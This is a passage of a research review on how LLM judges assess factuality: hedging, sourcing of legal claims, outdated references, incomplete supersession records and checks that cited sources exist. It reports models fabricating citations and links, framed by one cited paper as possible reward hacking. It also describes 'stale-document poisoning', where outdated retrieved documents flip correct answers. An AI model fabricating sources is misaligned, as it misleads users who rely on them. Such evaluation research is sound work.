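Some penalty for hedging may be reasonable. According to Fein and colleagues, a capable reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the 2024 study, the ideal judge ignores hedges. Ignoring them suits a pass-or-fail test of correctness, but the ranking is more suitable when the score also covers how useful and honest the answer is.

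A judge that doesn't know the answer might treat a hedge as evidence of error, but it is weak evidence. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. Models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, so a judge that rejected every hedged answer would miss most errors, and it would also reject the 11.1% of correct answers that were hedged.

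### Should a true claim need a source?

Whether marking down a true but unsourced claim is a mistake depends on what the score should measure. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should judge legal answers by their warrant. A claim has warrant if a legal authority supports it, applies to the case, is current, and has the legal force the answer gives it. The requirement covers claims that could change what a user does, such as whether to appeal.

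In the main example, a user has lost a US federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An answer that says yes can cite a real federal rule that sets a 30-day limit, but another part of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The citation is on the right subject, but a user who relied on it would have the wrong deadline.

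Suppose the answer is just "You have 60 days," which is true but has no source. A judge that strictly requires support for claims would reject it, because the user cannot check a deadline that could decide the case.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a less strict grading method. A grader links each claim to the authority it cites or implicitly relies on, so the grader could match "60 days" to the correct rule and mark it as supported. The method also has a label for claims that need no legal authority. It can still lead graders to reject correct claims. According to the paper, the likely causes are a collection of sources that omits the relevant authority and a grader who reads that authority too narrowly.

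Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the method on 18 answers they had written to six prompts, which gave 42 pairs of claims and authorities. Many answers cited real and relevant sources that did not support the advice. Blanket refusals also did badly, because they withheld information that the law did support. Taranukhin and Shwartz designed the prompts to expose such failures, so the pilot shows that graders can apply the labels but not how often real systems fail.

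The opposing view is that a factuality score should measure only truth. The 2024 hedging study takes this position by counting any change of verdict without a change in correctness as an error. By this standard, "You have 60 days" passes with or without a source, since adding a rule number wouldn't change the deadline. Mixing truth with sourcing in one score also makes it hard to tell whether a low-scoring model lacks knowledge or merely omits citations.

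The truth standard gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer. It would also pass "60 days" with an invented case attached, which could get a lawyer who relied on it into serious trouble. And it requires an evaluator who knows the answer or can find it. A judge that can't do either has to fall back on "not found".

Judges have the strongest reason to require support for an answer when people will act on it and must justify it to others, as in law. They have much less reason to require it for a trivia question. But whether or not a judge requires support, it shouldn't call the 60-day claim false, because nothing contradicts it.

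An evaluator who cares about both accuracy and sourcing can score them separately. A correct but unsourced answer such as "You have 60 days" would get full marks for accuracy. It would get zero for citations if the user had asked for a source, and no citation score otherwise.

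## How can a judge tell whether an answer is up to date?

The accuracy of an answer can also depend on the date. In the Arvenian example, parliament raised the notice period from thirty days to sixty last spring. A judge whose knowledge cutoff falls before that change may reject the correct answer, "sixty days", or accept the outdated one, "thirty days".

An evaluator can give the judge newer information, but judges don't always use it properly. In experiments, some judges relied on their own prior knowledge instead of the reference answer, and some relied on an incomplete list of replaced documents instead of the documents themselves.

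### True statements from after the cutoff

According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025, and the model would not accept that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that when Karpathy showed it news articles and images from that year, it called them fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it initially had no internet connection. The model accepted the date once it could look up current information.

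Users have reported similar mistakes in routine work. The forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* describes how the model checked a script's output in April 2025 and called its correct dates "far in the future". *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when Gemini 3 Pro was asked to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI, the summary of its reasoning called the text a "purely fictional scenario".

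None of these models was grading answers, so the cases show how the error can arise but not how often judges make it. The closest measurement comes from *HALLMARK*, where most of the models rejected more than half of the real papers from 2024 and 2025.

Some grading prompts probably make a judge more likely to mistake recent facts for fabrications. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the judge no reference answer and tells it to use only its own knowledge. The judge must look for signs of fabrication, including "suspiciously specific details" such as invented names, dates and statistics. A true answer about a product launched last month would contain names, dates and figures that the judge has never seen, so it could easily look invented.

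### Statements that used to be true

An outdated statement is harder to catch because it agrees with what the judge learned in training. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates models' knowledge cutoffs, asks when the boxer George Foreman died. He died on March 21, 2025, but a model with older training data might answer that he "is still alive as of 2025". The researchers warn that their evaluator model could give this answer a high score because it sounds reasonable. They found occasional top scores on questions about events after a model's cutoff, which they attribute to lucky guesses and evaluator errors. These scores were too rare to prevent the benchmark from locating the cutoffs.

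Reference answers can be out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used factuality benchmarks and found that a considerable portion of their samples were outdated. If the reference answer still names China as the world's most populous country, a judge that follows it will mark "India" wrong.

### When the reference contradicts the judge's beliefs

Even a current reference answer doesn't help if the judge ignores it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges would follow a reference that contradicted the answer they would give on their own. They replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked the judges whether other answers matched. A judge that followed its instructions would accept an answer that agreed with the false reference and reject the true answer.

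The researchers used two main kinds of replacement. For a question about the best goalkeeper, with Gianluigi Buffon as the original reference, the plausible swap was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The random swap was Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football. They kept only replacements that all 13 judges considered wrong. Each judge then graded two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement, under both references. The main measure is:

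Accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of 0. The table shows the gap in percentage points for six of the judges on two of the four datasets. SciQ consists of science questions, and FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time.

| Judge | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | FreshQA, random swap | FreshQA, plausible swap |
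|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 26.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

With random swaps on SciQ, Llama's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The judges' most common mistake was rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. Such answers made up only half the cases, so if Llama had rejected all of them and made no other mistakes, its accuracy would have been 50%. It must also have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference.

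The judges failed because the reference conflicted with their beliefs, not because they misunderstood the matching task. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer to a question as the new reference, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. The gap was also larger when the replacement was a famous person, about whom a judge probably has stronger beliefs.

The gap was smaller for facts that change often than for facts that never change. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges have weaker or less confident beliefs about facts that change often, so they follow the reference more readily. This should help with questions such as who currently runs a company. A rule that stood for decades and then changed once may be riskier, because the judge has probably seen the old version many times. The study did not test such cases separately.

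The random swaps probably overstate the problem for real updates, which usually replace one plausible answer with another. With plausible swaps on FreshQA, GPT-4o was the only judge in the table with a gap above 2 points.

The paper concludes that even strong judges often fail, but GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B also did much better than the ordinary version, so training a model to reason before it answers may help. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not reliably help. With this prompt, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ fell from 22.0 to 17.8 points for plausible swaps but rose from 48.7 to 66.2 for random ones. More direct instructions reduced the random-swap gap to 34.1 points.

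*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge when it compared answers with a reference. On 50 examples, its average kappa with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. In one disagreement, the question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being judged also said yes, but it recommended sandpaper and motor oil, following a deliberately implausible passage in the model's prompt. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was harmful.

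That verdict was wrong under the task's rules, but most users would want a judge to flag motor oil. A judge's own knowledge also helps when the reference answer is outdated, as in the population example. An evaluator could therefore ask the judge to report both whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference itself seems wrong.

Newer models can still have trouble setting aside what they know. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer questions only from a passage, it was about 31 points less accurate when the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than when the passage agreed with it. GPT-5.2 was answering questions rather than judging answers, so the result doesn't directly contradict GPT-5's good performance as a judge.

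### Amended laws with an expert-checked reference

A judge did well on recent changes in German law when it had a detailed reference answer. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built 312 questions that each depend on which version of a statute applied on a particular date. 115 of them cover amendments made after November 1, 2024, which is after the knowledge cutoffs of the two models that answered them, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

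In one question, a tenant objects to a termination notice by email in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until January 1, 2025, but an email has been enough since then. A model trained only on the old rule will wrongly label the objection invalid.

The prompt for the judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, included the question and a reference answer, so the judge did not need prior information about the amendment. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the reference answers, and legal experts checked them, keeping 312 of 697 question-answer pairs. For the tenant's case, the reference answer includes the name of the provision, the rule in force in February 2025 and the reason an email satisfies it.

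A legal expert independently scored 192 answers to 48 of the questions. The judge's kappa with the expert was 0.751 overall, 0.821 on questions about the recent amendments, and 0.696 on questions about an older version of a single provision. Agreement was highest on whether the answer reached the right outcome (0.860) and lowest on whether it cited the right provisions (0.549).

These results show that a judge can apply a detailed, current reference, but not that it can work out which law is current. The judge is newer than the two models it graded, so its training data may have included some of the amendments. These references were true and explained the rule, which may have made them easier to follow than those of Lee and colleagues, but neither study tested this.

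### Replaced documents and incomplete records

Evaluators rarely have an expert-checked answer for every question. A record of which documents have replaced others is easier to obtain and can help, but it often has gaps. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested how judges respond to those gaps.

The researchers used RFCs, the numbered documents that define many internet standards. The RFC Editor's index records when one RFC replaces another, so they did not need people to label the correct answers. They selected 48 replacements, including RFC 5321, which replaced RFC 2821 in 2008 as the specification of the protocol for sending email.

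Each question asks which document specifies a particular subject on a particular date. The researchers wrote three answers for each replacement and paired it with a decoy from a different set of RFCs:

| Type of answer | Document it cites | Date in the question | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old RFC | After the replacement | No |
| Control | The new RFC | After the replacement | Yes |
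| Date control | The old RFC | Before the replacement | Yes |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one has updated but not replaced | After the update | Yes |

A judge that objects to every old document would catch the faults but wrongly reject the date controls. One that treats every newer document on the same subject as a replacement would wrongly reject the decoys.

The prompt contained the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs. The researchers removed any sentence in an abstract that stated the replacement or named the other RFC, so the judge usually had to infer the replacement. In some runs, they added a line from the record giving the cited RFC's status.

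A fault counted as caught only if the judge objected that the cited RFC had been replaced. Counting every objection would have been misleading. When given both texts but no record, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 controls, but none of its objections was that the cited RFC was out of date.

Every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults when given a complete record. A lookup in the same record, with no language model, would have caught all 48, so this result is weak evidence of the judges' own ability.

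The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record. For the 24 RFCs affected, the record line now wrongly read "in force". They also tried three other ways of presenting the same incomplete record: changing the line to "no replacement recorded", labeling it an unverified note from an automated tool, and adding a warning that the record might omit replacements. The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught.

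| Judge | Texts only | Record line "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Given the same two texts, every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Gemini caught 23 faults from the texts alone and only 1 when the record line listed the RFC as "in force". When the judges missed a fault, they nearly always passed the answer without objection.

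A second random choice of missing replacements gave similar results. The number of faults caught fell from 22 to 4 for Gemini, 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, 19 to 12 for Claude and 17 to 0 for Gemma. Half of the 24 faults were the same as before, so these results are only partly new evidence.

"No replacement recorded" is true even when the record is missing an entry. But judges who saw this wording still missed most of the outdated RFCs they had stopped catching, which suggests that they took a missing entry as evidence that the RFC was current.

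The unverified label and the warning restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. But false alarms also returned. The next table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly called outdated.

| Judge | Texts only | Incomplete record, "in force" | Unverified note | Warning about gaps |
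|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record line was correct for every decoy, because none of those RFCs had been replaced. Shah and colleagues therefore think the warning made Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude rely on the texts again. It did not seem to make them better at weighing the record against the texts. Some false alarms are defensible. For example, all four judges flagged RFC 6810, which the index lists as in force even though RFC 8210 introduced a newer version of the same protocol.

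The judges may have relied on the record because nothing in the prompt suggested it had gaps. That would explain why the warning helped three of them, but the experiment can't establish the cause. In a follow-up run, the researchers let judges report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini reported a disagreement for 14 of the 24 faults, so it had detected many of the conflicts. Gemma did so for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none.

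Judges may be less able to catch faults from the texts alone in other collections. A new RFC often repeats much of the old one's title and abstract, and the judges seem to have used this similarity as a clue. Every decoy they flagged from the texts alone had nearly the same title as the newer RFC. For the 15 replacements with clearly different titles, GPT-5.5 caught 13 faults, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma only 2. Contract amendments may look nothing like the original, so judges could miss more of them.

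The test is small and covers only cases where a whole document is replaced. Laws often change one article at a time, and those changes may be harder to detect.

### Outdated documents in search results

Search can also supply a judge with outdated evidence. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied this problem in models that answer questions. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance or rules had changed. They counted how often a model answered correctly by itself but switched to a wrong answer after reading an outdated document.

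This happened to 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the prompt didn't tell them to trust the document. When the prompt told them to follow it, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a newer model.

Judges are often told to rely on the evidence supplied, so they may be vulnerable in the same way, although the study did not test judges. Such instructions work well when the evidence is current. In the study, the models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials.

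Adding dates helped only a little. In 50 of the cases, the researchers kept the old document and changed only the question's date, so that the document was valid on one date and outdated on the other. The models' answers changed little. But when the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

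### A procedure for checking currency

These results suggest a five-step check for each claim that could have changed.

1. **State the question's date.** The prompt should give the date the question is about, as well as today's date. A prompt in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tells a verifier to judge an answer "AS OF" a stated year and not to count an answer that became true only later. The prompt for a critic in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) also separates plans from completed events. If an election took place after the stated date, an answer can say that it was scheduled but not who won.

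2. **Retrieve dated evidence.** The evaluator should search for the version that applied on the question's date. Dates should come from the sources themselves, because date labels alone can shift a judge's verdict.

3. **Compare validity periods.** The evaluator records when each version took effect and when it stopped applying. A version applies on date D if start ≤ D < end. If Arvenia's notice period rose to sixty days on May 1, "thirty days" is right for a notice given in April and wrong for one given in June.

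4. **Treat a missing entry as unknown.** A recorded replacement shows that a document is outdated, but the absence of one doesn't show that it is current. The judge should be able to answer "unknown", and to report a conflict between the record and the documents.

5. **Test the judge with date controls.** The evaluator should give it the same answer with one date before the change and another after it, and check that the verdict changes.

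An ordinary web search may not be enough for the second step. Without sources, Claude Sonnet 3.7 got a perfect score for the legal outcome on 24% of the German questions about recent amendments. This rose to 63% with web search and 87% with a retrieval system that selected statutes by date. On questions about older law, models with web search did significantly better when the relevant date was more recent. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favor current versions of a law even when a question concerns an earlier one.

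A judge with search also needs a direct instruction to check whether a fact has changed. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight models with search on recent deaths and departures from office in *BLINDTOCHANGE*. One request was for British computer scientists who could write a foreword. Tony Hoare had been an obvious suggestion, but he died in March 2026. When asked directly whether such a person was alive, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time in nearly all setups at high reasoning effort. When the request did not mention the person, the accuracy of models using their own search tools fell by a median of 27.5 points. Most of these failures occurred because the model never searched to check whether the person was still alive.

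Some evaluation software already includes judges that can search. In *Real-Time Fact Checking for LLM Outputs*, D'Angelo describes one in the testing tool Promptfoo that checks time-sensitive facts. Findings by Phukan and colleagues suggest that the judge's instructions should name the facts to check.

Comparing validity periods is stricter than checking the answer alone. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025), the performance of eight models on questions from Wikipedia fell by an average of 21.7% when they had to give the correct start date as well as the correct answer. A wrong start date doesn't make a current answer false, but it can indicate uncertainty in the model about when the fact began to apply. Once the evaluator has the dates, ordinary software can compare them instead of the judge.

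For the fourth step, the evaluator could first look up each cited document in the record. If the record lists no replacement, the judge would compare the texts without seeing the record line. Based on the counts in the RFC test, this method would have caught 47 of the 48 faults with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. With the incomplete record in the prompt, Gemini caught 25, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught 33 each, and Gemma caught 23. The method would have wrongly flagged between 6 and 9 of the 48 decoys, so a person should review the flagged documents before the evaluator lowers a score.

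Date controls matter because a high catch rate can hide a judge that rejects everything old. In a pilot for the RFC test, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults, about as many as the best judges, but also called 43 of the 48 date controls outdated or not yet published. Subtracting the false alarms from the catches gives:

42/48 − 43/48 = −2 percentage points

A score near zero means the judge barely distinguishes an outdated document from one that was current on the date in question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, including one of a correct answer passing, reduced Qwen's false alarms on date controls from 43 to 5.

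## How can an automated evaluation check that a source exists?

An automated evaluation can check that a source exists by comparing the reference with outside records, such as bibliographic databases, court records or web archives. Software can do most of this without a language model. Interpreting a failed search is the hard part, because every database has gaps.

### The check step by step

1. **Extract the reference.** Software splits the reference into title, authors, year, venue and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). Mistakes here can make real works look fake. In the withdrawn version of İlter's audit, 154 citations counted as broken links. In 116 of them the software had attached stray text to the DOI, and in 33 it had cut the DOI short.

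2. **Normalize the fields.** Titles lose their capitals and punctuation, and authors' names shrink to surnames, so that differences in format don't count as mismatches.

3. **Search by identifier and by title.** These searches should be separate, because a mistyped DOI doesn't make a paper fictional. *MagTrace* (2026), an evaluation based on research into magnetic order, looks up titles in the database Crossref and then in OpenAlex, because Crossref covers older work poorly. It saves every result, so the researchers can rescore the answers later without repeating the searches.

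4. **Compare the reference with the closest records.** The rule has to tolerate small differences but not different works.

5. **Assign a label.** "Found" means that the main fields match one record, "not found" that no search produced a plausible match, and "conflicting" that some fields match a real work and others contradict it. Some cases remain too close to call. *MagTrace* left 41 of 589 citations unscored because the closest title was too similar to reject and too different to accept.

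Zhao, Tang and Qian use a formula for the fourth step. They retrieve up to five candidates from each of two databases by title, plus any record under the DOI, and score each one:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames and v the similarity of the venues, each from 0 to 1. The year score y is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a difference of one year and 0 otherwise. A total score of at least 0.85 means the citation is labelled "existing", and a score of at least 0.60 but below 0.85 means it is labelled "unresolved". If the score is lower or the search returns no candidates, the label is "fabricated".

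A reference with a real paper's title, year and journal but invented authors scores 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80 and is classed as unresolved. If the authors are right but the year is badly wrong, the reference scores 0.85 and just passes.

The researchers checked 100 of the labels by hand. They agreed with 31 of the 32 "existing" labels and 29 of the 33 "fabricated" ones. Of the 35 unresolved references, they found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, and they could not resolve the other 15. Unresolved references therefore need a closer look, because counting them all as real or all as fabricated would lead to many mistakes.

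Xu, Qiu and colleagues built CiteVerifier for large audits (*GhostCite*, 2026). It compares only titles, searching academic databases first and then the web. If both searches fail, a language model rereads the reference in case the software split it wrongly, and the search starts again. A title passes if its similarity to a real one exceeds 0.9, which allows a difference of about one or two words in a long title. Only 0.4% of citations to real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of model-generated citations.

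A rule that checks only the title can't catch a reference that gives a real title with false authors, and such references are common. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found 30 hallucinated references. Thirteen seemed entirely invented, and the other 17 combined a real title with a wrong or made-up author, venue or year.

### A real identifier on the wrong paper

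The opposite combination is an invented title with a real identifier. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which classifies 100 fabricated citations from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, includes one that credits "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks" to Alex Wang and four others, dates it to 2021, and adds an arXiv identifier.

The identifier search finds a real paper, so a check that tests only whether the link works would pass the reference. A check that also compares the fields would catch the problem, because the paper it finds has a completely different title and different authors.

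The title search then helps explain the conflict. If it finds a paper with the cited title and authors, the identifier is just a mistake. If it finds nothing, the reference probably describes a work that doesn't exist, and the study classifies this reference as fabricated. Either way, the checker should report "conflicting" and list the fields that disagree, so a person can see why.

Legal citations can fail in the same way. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that volume and page is actually Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

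Testing identifiers alone misses most faults. In *HALLMARK*, a baseline that checked only whether the DOI worked caught 21.8% of the faulty references, partly because many references have no DOI to test.

Evaluators also have to decide which conflicts count as fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title cited with another work's authors as fabricated. This choice can change which checker ranks first, as it did when Kim and colleagues stopped counting real works with wrong details as hallucinations.

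### Dead links and fabricated links

When a web address doesn't load, the model may have invented it or the page may have disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Their software requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for an archived copy from any date. They counted the link as dead if there was a copy, since the page must once have existed, and as fabricated if there was none.

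Some publishers block automated requests with a 403 error. The researchers did not count these links as failures. When they tried such links in a real browser, 99.7% worked.

They tested ten systems with web search on research questions. Two were deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The table shows six of the ten.

| System | Links | Failed to load | Fabricated | Dead |
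|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The ten systems each fabricated between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. The pooled rate was 10.7% for the two deep-research agents and 4.8% for the other eight systems, but most of the agents' links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent had a lower fabrication rate than six of the other eight systems, so the evidence doesn't show that deep research in general leads to more fabrication.

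Fabricated and dead links seem to need different remedies. About two thirds of the OpenAI agent's failed links were dead pages, which a fresher search index would help to avoid. None of GPT-4.1's or GPT-4o's failed links had an archived copy, and Rao and colleagues suspect that these models made up some addresses instead of taking them from search results.

Gaps in the Wayback Machine's archive push the fabrication rates up, even though the researchers describe those rates as lower bounds. If the archive never copied a real page, the page counts as fabricated once it goes offline. A missing copy is therefore good evidence of fabrication only for the kinds of site that the archive covers well.

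Rao and colleagues also turned their check into a tool called urlhealth and let three newer models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures leave out links whose status the tool couldn't determine, which made up about 20% of the final links for GPT-5.1 and Claude. In a browser test of 600 undetermined links, 11% were broken. At that rate, about another 2% of each model's links would be broken, which is more than the tool found. GPT-5.1 also gave only 11.1 links per question with the tool, compared with 46.4 in a larger test without it, so it may have improved partly by citing less.

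A model also has to act on the tool's results. GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers didn't work.

### How much depends on the database

Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, shows how far a database's coverage can change a measured hallucination rate. Four models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. Software extracted the statute articles they cited and looked for each in a citation graph, a record of which court decisions cite which articles. The score for an answer is:

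Citation grounding = cited articles found in the graph / all cited articles

Ovcharov scored the same answers with two versions of the graph. The first had about 467,000 citation records, and the second, from the same court register ten weeks later, had 331 million. The table shows the average share of citations that each version failed to find, which a reader could easily mistake for a hallucination rate.

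| Model | Not found, small graph | Not found, large graph |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% |

The small graph mostly lacked articles that courts seldom cite. If a graph contains each court citation with probability p, an article that courts have cited k times appears in it with probability:

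1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one citation in a thousand is collected, an article that courts have cited 100 times has about a 10% chance of appearing, and one with 5,000 citations has a 99% chance. A model that cites articles that courts cite less often therefore seems to hallucinate more. Using this formula and the size of the small graph, Ovcharov could predict the models' scores with an average error of 0.018, without knowing anything about the models.

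A separate register of legislation showed that the large graph was more accurate. Ovcharov looked up 54 citations that the small graph had rejected from a fifth system, and all 54 were real articles. The large graph rejected only four citations by the systems in the study. Two had article numbers beyond the end of the code they named, such as Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no court decision in the graph cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may be a repealed article.

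Ovcharov concludes that the check can detect fabricated article numbers but can't rank models. With the small graph, the scores reflect which articles it contained. With the large one, almost every citation passes, and the best and worst models differ by only 0.010. No two models differed significantly at any graph size tested, although a test with more than 100 questions might reveal small differences. The evidence that the check can detect fabrications is also thin, since only two of the four rejections were confirmed fabrications. But the comparison between graphs gives strong reason to report a database's size and date alongside any hallucination rate based on it.

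Coverage causes similar problems for academic references. Xu and colleagues ran CiteVerifier on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and only 739 (29.2%) were invalid.

The team also checked 400 references that the tool had passed and found no invalid ones. A sample that small can't rule out an error rate of 0.7%, at which the tool would have missed more than 15,000 invalid references.

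Databases can also contain entries for works that don't exist. Xu and colleagues traced one reference to a Google Scholar entry that existed only because other papers had cited the supposed article. The volume and page numbers did not fit the journal, and the journal's archive had no such paper. An entry created this way doesn't show that the work was published.

Ready-made tools have the same trouble with real references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tests five of them on 33 problematic references and 71 genuine ones:

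| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, so the ranking of the tools could easily change. But every tool flagged more than a quarter of the genuine references, partly because of poor extraction and incomplete databases.

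### Plain look-up and a judge that searches

An LLM judge with web search can find works that the databases lack. Naboulsi used both methods to check 40,840 citations from open-weight models. Software first looked them up in five databases. A judge with search then examined the 31,980 that the look-up had not confirmed.

On 50 citations that Naboulsi had labeled by hand, look-up alone had an accuracy of 46.0%, and look-up with the judge had an accuracy of 96.0%. However, 88% of these citations were real, so a system that called every citation real would have had an accuracy of 88%.

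Naboulsi therefore labeled a second set of 150, with more fabrications. After weighting to reflect the full collection, the combined system's accuracy was 0.719, compared with 0.546 for calling everything real. The results also show where the errors arose:

- **References the judge restored.** When the judge ruled that a reference was real after the look-up had failed to confirm it, it was right in 43 of 45 cases.
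- **References the judge called fabricated.** It was right in 48 of 60 cases, so its main mistake was to reject real works.
- **References the look-up accepted.** Only 12 of 20 were right. The judge had not seen these, and Naboulsi later had it examine 6,852 accepted references that were at risk of the same error.

Naboulsi labeled both sets without a second labeler, so we don't know how often another person would have agreed. The result still suggests that a judge with search can identify real works that a database is missing, and that database matches also need checking.

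A searching judge can also change during a study. Naboulsi found that for part of the run, the judge recorded no checking effort for many more citations than before:

| Part of the run | Citations judged | No checking effort recorded | Called fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16,500 | 1.6% | 36.9% |
| Middle | 7,500 | 12.9% | 49.1% |
| Last | 7,980 | 1.1% | 49.8% |

The mix of citations hardly changed, so the models being tested didn't cause the rise in fabrication verdicts. The drop in searching doesn't fully explain the rise either, because the verdicts stayed harsh after searching recovered.

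Naboulsi had the judge reassess 500 citations with the same prompts. Among the 250 from the first part of the run, 29 verdicts changed from "unverifiable" to "fabricated" and only 3 changed the other way. The judge seems to have become more likely to treat missing evidence as proof of fabrication, though the cause is unknown. An evaluator could detect such a change early by including the same hand-labeled references in every batch.

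Xu and colleagues found that 13 models averaged only 38% accuracy at judging references, even with search enabled. In *HALLMARK*, access to databases raised GPT-5.1's detection rate for fabricated references from 83.7% to 96.7%, but the share of real references it rejected also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. It tended to make the mistake of flagging a reference as soon as one database had no match.

Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or a record contradicts it. They also tested a two-stage system in which their rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, settles the clear cases and passes the rest to a model that can search. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99.0% of faulty references and rejected 3.7% of real ones. If 5% of references were faulty, about 58% of its rejections would be correct, compared with 33% for the best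 model without search. Because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark, it may do worse on other data.

### Agents that check legal citations

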